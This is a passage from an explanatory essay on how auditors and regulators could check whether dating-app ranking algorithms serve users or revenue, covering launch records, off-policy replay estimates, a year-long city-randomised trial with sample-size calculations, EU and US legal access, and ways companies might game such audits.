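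Previously, independent researchers could rarely check whose interest a recommender system serves. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes the best-known experiments run with a platform's help, in which Meta let academics change the feeds of real Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 election. Researchers in such projects depend on the company, which decides whether to give them access at all.

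The method would work poorly for dating. Stray and colleagues couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use dating apps. An extension can reorder only the profiles that the company has already sent, so if CoupLink doesn't send Aiko's profile, no extension can move it to the top. An extension also changes what only one person in a possible match sees. *Outer Limits* (2026) adds that participants in these experiments each start from a different personal feed. Social media researchers can avoid this problem by showing everyone the same invented posts, but showing invented dating profiles to lonely people would be cruel.

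### Reading the company's objectives and decisions

An auditor with access to the company's records could check directly what outsiders have to infer: which event the models learn to predict, what information they use, and how the software changes the order after scoring everyone. Reading the strategy documents isn't enough. On the Texan app, the managers wanted matches but the algorithm favoured likes, and only someone who read the code or tested it would have noticed.

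An outsider may learn more from the record of which changes the company launched than from the code. In an invented example, a company tested 200 changes in two years. Most either helped both users and revenue or hurt both, but 40 helped one and hurt the other.

| Result of the test | Changes tested | Changes launched |
|---|---|---|
| More good dates, less revenue | 20 | 2 |
| Fewer good dates, more revenue | 20 | 17 |

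The company may have a decent excuse for any one of these decisions, but together they would show that it puts revenue first, whatever it promises in its mission statement.

A company's launch decisions would show no such pattern if it never measured whether users had good dates. A regulator could address this by requiring the company to survey users about their dates in every large test. A company that expects an inspection will also word its memos carefully. That problem is harder to solve, though the company couldn't hide 40 launch decisions as easily.

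### Replaying old records

An auditor can also estimate how another ranking would have done without showing it to anybody. The company's logs record whom the app showed and what happened. The auditor gives more weight to the introductions that the new ranking would have made more often, and less to the others. If $\pi_0$ is the chance that the current ranking makes an introduction, $\pi$ is the chance that the new one would make it, and $m$ is 1 if it led to a good date and 0 if not, the estimated rate of good dates over $n$ introductions is

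$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{0,k}}\, m_k$$

Suppose the app made 1,000 introductions to two kinds of women, those like Aiko and those like Emi:

| | Introductions | Good dates | Share under the new ranking | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women like Aiko | 100 | 8 | 60% | 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 |
| Women like Emi | 900 | 36 | 40% | 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44 |

The current ranking produced 44 good dates. The estimate for the new one is 8 × 6 + 36 × 0.44, or about 64. But each date with a woman like Aiko counts as six, which also multiplies the effect of luck by six. If four of those eight dates had gone badly, the estimate would have been about 40, no better than the current ranking's total, which would also have fallen to 40.

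Hayashi, Goda and Saito (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Matching Markets*, explain that this problem is especially bad for dating and job sites because mutual matches are rare, so a few lucky ones can swing the estimate. The researchers apply the weights only to the first yes, which is more common, and use a model to predict the second. They tried this on records from the job site Wantedly Visit, where companies can write to job seekers, and compared the estimates with the results of a real experiment on the site. One of their two methods was clearly more accurate than the usual ones in most comparisons.

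The usual weighting method correctly picked the new ranking as the better one most of the time, but it did so because it overestimated that ranking. An auditor who judged the method by whether it picked the winner would have trusted it for a bad reason.

Replaying works only if the current ranking sometimes shows the people whom the new one would favour. If Aiko never reaches the top of CoupLink's list, the logs contain nothing about her and the weight would require dividing by zero. A regulator could ask companies to fill, say, one place in 50 at random and to log the probability of each introduction. (Hayashi and colleagues had to estimate those probabilities because they couldn't reconstruct them.)

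The formula also treats each introduction separately, as if Aiko had time for everybody, so it doesn't account for the kind of crowding that spoiled the Danish job advice. The logs may contain likes, matches and perhaps reported dates, but they won't show who is happy a year later.

### A trial that follows people for a year

To find out whether a better ranking would improve users' lives, someone has to assign users to rankings at random and follow up later. For example, an auditor could give some new users the company's current ranking and others one tuned to reports of good dates, then ask them twelve months after they join whether they are in a relationship they are glad of. The auditor would ask everyone who joined during the enrolment period, including those who have deleted the app, and would count relationships that began elsewhere. Otherwise an app could look good by drawing people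 away from other ways of meeting. Prices and labels must be the same in both groups, since OkCupid's false match scores changed how people behaved.

Suppose that 10% would say yes under the current ranking, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 12%. By the usual standards, the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of people needed in each group is

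$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.10\times 0.90 + 0.12\times 0.88)}{(0.12-0.10)^2} \approx 3{,}830$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%.

This would be enough if users didn't affect each other. Because they do, the auditor has to randomise whole cities, as Rios and colleagues did in Texas. People in the same city share its rents, its bars and its ratio of men to women, so 500 answers from one city tell us less than 500 answers from all over the country. If $m$ is the number of answers per city and $\rho$ is the correlation between people in the same city, the sample has to grow by a factor of

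$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 499 \times 0.01 = 5.99$$

Each group then needs about 23,000 answers from 46 cities. The correlation of 0.01 is a guess, and the size of the trial depends heavily on it:

| Correlation within a city | How far a city's rate typically is from the average | Answers per group | Cities per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 percentage point | 5,700 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 3 percentage points | 23,000 | 46 |
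| 0.05 | 7 percentage points | 99,500 | 199 |

Collecting 5,000 answers per city instead of 500 would hardly help, since the trial would still need 40 cities in each group. It would help more to survey the cities a year earlier, pair those with similar rates, and randomise within each pair. Even so, only an app with users in dozens of separate cities could run this trial. A smaller company would have to accept detecting only larger differences or measure an earlier outcome, such as second dates.

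Many people won't answer. Of the 16,823 people who completed Stray and colleagues' first survey, 3,739 (22%) completed the last one a few months later. If 40% answer in the dating trial, the auditor has to invite 1,250 people in each city to get 500 answers.

A worse problem is that people who leave happy may be the least likely to answer the survey. Suppose that out of every 1,000 users, 100 are in a good relationship under the current ranking and 120 under the new one, and that 30% of these users answer, compared with half of the others. The measured rates would be 6.3% and 7.6%, a gain of 1.3 percentage points instead of 2. Now suppose the new ranking finds people partners sooner, so they have partly forgotten the app by the time of the survey and only 24% of them answer. The measured rate for the new ranking would fall to 6.1%, making it look slightly worse than the old one even though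 it is better.

The auditor can reduce this bias by asking for a phone number and agreeing on a payment when people join, and by trying harder to reach a random sample of those who don't reply. If that sample is happier than the people who answered at once, the auditor can correct the estimate. At $20 an answer, 46,000 answers would cost $920,000, far less than Match Group gave up in one quarter to test and change Tinder.

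Consent is difficult when the auditor randomises cities, because nobody in Houston, for example, can opt out of a change to whom everyone else there sees. But companies change their rankings all the time without asking, and the trial compares the current ranking with one the auditor has good reason to think is better. It seems enough to tell users that a trial is under way and to ask each of them for permission to follow up. Deliberately testing a worse ranking would be much harder to justify.

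The answers could reveal an affair or someone's sexuality, so an independent body should hold them. The company would give that body a contact list and a record of which ranking each city had, and would get back only totals.

The trial alone can't show anyone's motives. A gain would show that the company could serve its users better, but not that it had known this. If the trial found no gain, the current ranking might already be as good as anyone can make it, or the company's data might contain too little about who suits whom.

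### Telling delay from poor prediction

An auditor can check whether the people a company shows its users are the ones it rates highest. A company that predicts badly still shows its highest-rated people, who turn out to be unsuitable, while a company that delays good matches shows others instead. If the company's only score predicts renewals, the auditor will first have to build a prediction of good dates from the company's data.

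There are also innocent reasons for a gap. The Texas algorithm, for example, held back some likely matches to produce more in total. The auditor has to rule out explanations like that one:

| What the auditor finds | An innocent explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The company tested a ranking that led to more good dates, then dropped it | The gain was uncertain, or the ranking harmed some users | Records showing that managers accepted the gain but dropped the ranking because it cut revenue |
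| The app holds back people it rates highly for a user | Those people already have more likes than they can answer | The app holds them back longer from users who spend more |
| Matches get worse as a renewal date approaches | The app shows the best candidates first, so lists get worse with time | People who joined on the same day but renew on another date see no such fall |
| Excellent matches appear as soon as someone cancels | New people happened to join that week | The app had rated the same people highly for weeks without showing them |

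A change in match quality around a subscriber's renewal date would be especially telling, because the date her card is charged has nothing to do with who suits her. An auditor could check for this fairly easily with logs from a few thousand subscribers. The auditor should look for sudden rises as well as falls, since a company that wants someone to renew might give her one promising match the day before.

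Even a clear pattern might not be deliberate. Software trained to maximise renewals could learn that showing certain lists in the last week of a subscription leads more people to renew, much as the algorithm in Abeliuk and colleagues' game learned which payoffs kept people asking for another machine. The delay becomes deliberate once managers know about it and leave it in place. To show that they did, the auditor needs emails, minutes and test reports as well as logs.

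### Who could demand the records

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders the strongest rights to a platform's data. Vetted researchers can request data from very large platforms to study "systemic risks" in the EU (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, *FAQs*, 2025). These requests can cover internal data (European Commission, *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). Very large platforms must also pay for a yearly external audit. KPMG (2026) counted 23 platforms and two search engines with that duty as of 2025.

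But these rules also apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the main dating apps have far fewer. Tinder's *Regulatory disclosures* put its monthly average at fewer than 15 million in the second half of 2024. Bumble's *Digital Services Act Monthly active recipients* puts its number for the second half of 2025 at "well below 45 million". Facebook Dating may be an exception, because it is part of Facebook, which is on the Commission's list.

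Researchers who wanted Facebook Dating's data would still have to show that they were studying a systemic risk. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) gives examples including illegal content, harm to elections, and discrimination. A study of whether the app favours one ethnic group would fit easily, but a study of whether it takes too long to find people a partner might not. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, handles requests to companies based in Ireland. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* requires the data to be limited in scope and necessary for the research. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers who took part in an 18-month pilot programme, warns that significant barriers remain in practice.

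A threshold based on total users makes sense for threats to elections but works poorly for dating, because an app with five million users could arrange a large share of a country's new relationships. Lawmakers could require the same access from dating services above a much lower threshold.

Consumer regulators can already act against smaller companies, as they did with Tinder's prices. Tinder announced in 2022 that it would phase out age-based pricing everywhere. According to the Dutch regulator ACM, after talks with the European Commission and consumer authorities, Tinder also agreed to tell users when a discount was personalised and what the software had based it on, such as their interest in the paid version. Outsiders were able to expose the practice because they could see the prices, and they would have had much more trouble with a ranking.

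Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, the Commission could itself investigate the most widespread breaches of consumer law. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that the Commission expects the new rules to prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, a figure that includes the value of lost time. Counting time matters for dating because it is most of what users lose when their search for a partner stalls.

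In the United States, the FTC can order companies to file reports about their practices without first accusing them of anything, and users' arbitration agreements don't bind it. It could ask the largest dating companies to report every ranking test of the past five years, how each one affected dates and revenue, and what the company decided. This is probably the quickest way to learn whether any of them has rejected a better ranking to protect its income.

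Users can seldom get such records through the courts, because they agreed to arbitration when they signed up. Shareholders can sue for board records instead. A Match Group shareholder has done so in Delaware, to investigate whether directors paid enough attention to reports of sexual assault by users (Law360's *Match Group Hit With Del. Suit Over Dating App Safety*). A shareholder could also seek board records about ranking, but these may contain little about individual tests, and an investor who found that stalling was profitable might not object.

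### How a company could game the audit

Once a regulator publishes the share of users who are in a good relationship after a year, companies will try to raise it, and the easiest ways may not help anyone. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 new users find a partner, but only four of the 200 who are hardest to match do. If the company makes those 200 feel unwelcome and they leave before the auditor starts counting, its success rate rises from 10% to 12% (96 out of 800), even though there are four fewer relationships. The trial was designed to detect an improvement of this size.

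The auditor can prevent this by counting everyone who creates an account and publishing results separately for groups such as people over 50. But a company could still look better than its competitors by aiming its advertising at people who would soon find a partner anyway. Comparing two rankings on the same app avoids this problem, because randomisation spreads such people evenly across both groups.

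A company that surveys its own users can skew the results. It could ask the morning after a first date, when people are more cheerful than they are three weeks later, after the other person has stopped replying. It could also ask only users who are still active, or word the question so that "yes" is the polite answer. An independent auditor should therefore write and send the questions. Where possible, the auditor should ask both members of each couple, because otherwise a ranking that pleases one person at the other's expense could score as well as one that pleases both.

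Some ways of gaming the trial would be harder to catch. A company that knew which cities were in the trial could spend more on events and customer service there. It could also run its best ranking during the audit and return to the old one afterwards, as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran clean only during emissions tests. Regular checks of the live code and logs would make this risky. The auditor could also keep a few measures secret until the trial ended, such as whether people felt pressured into a relationship or had stopped seeing their friends. If the published measure improved while the secret ones got worse, the company was probably trying to raise its score rather than serve its users.
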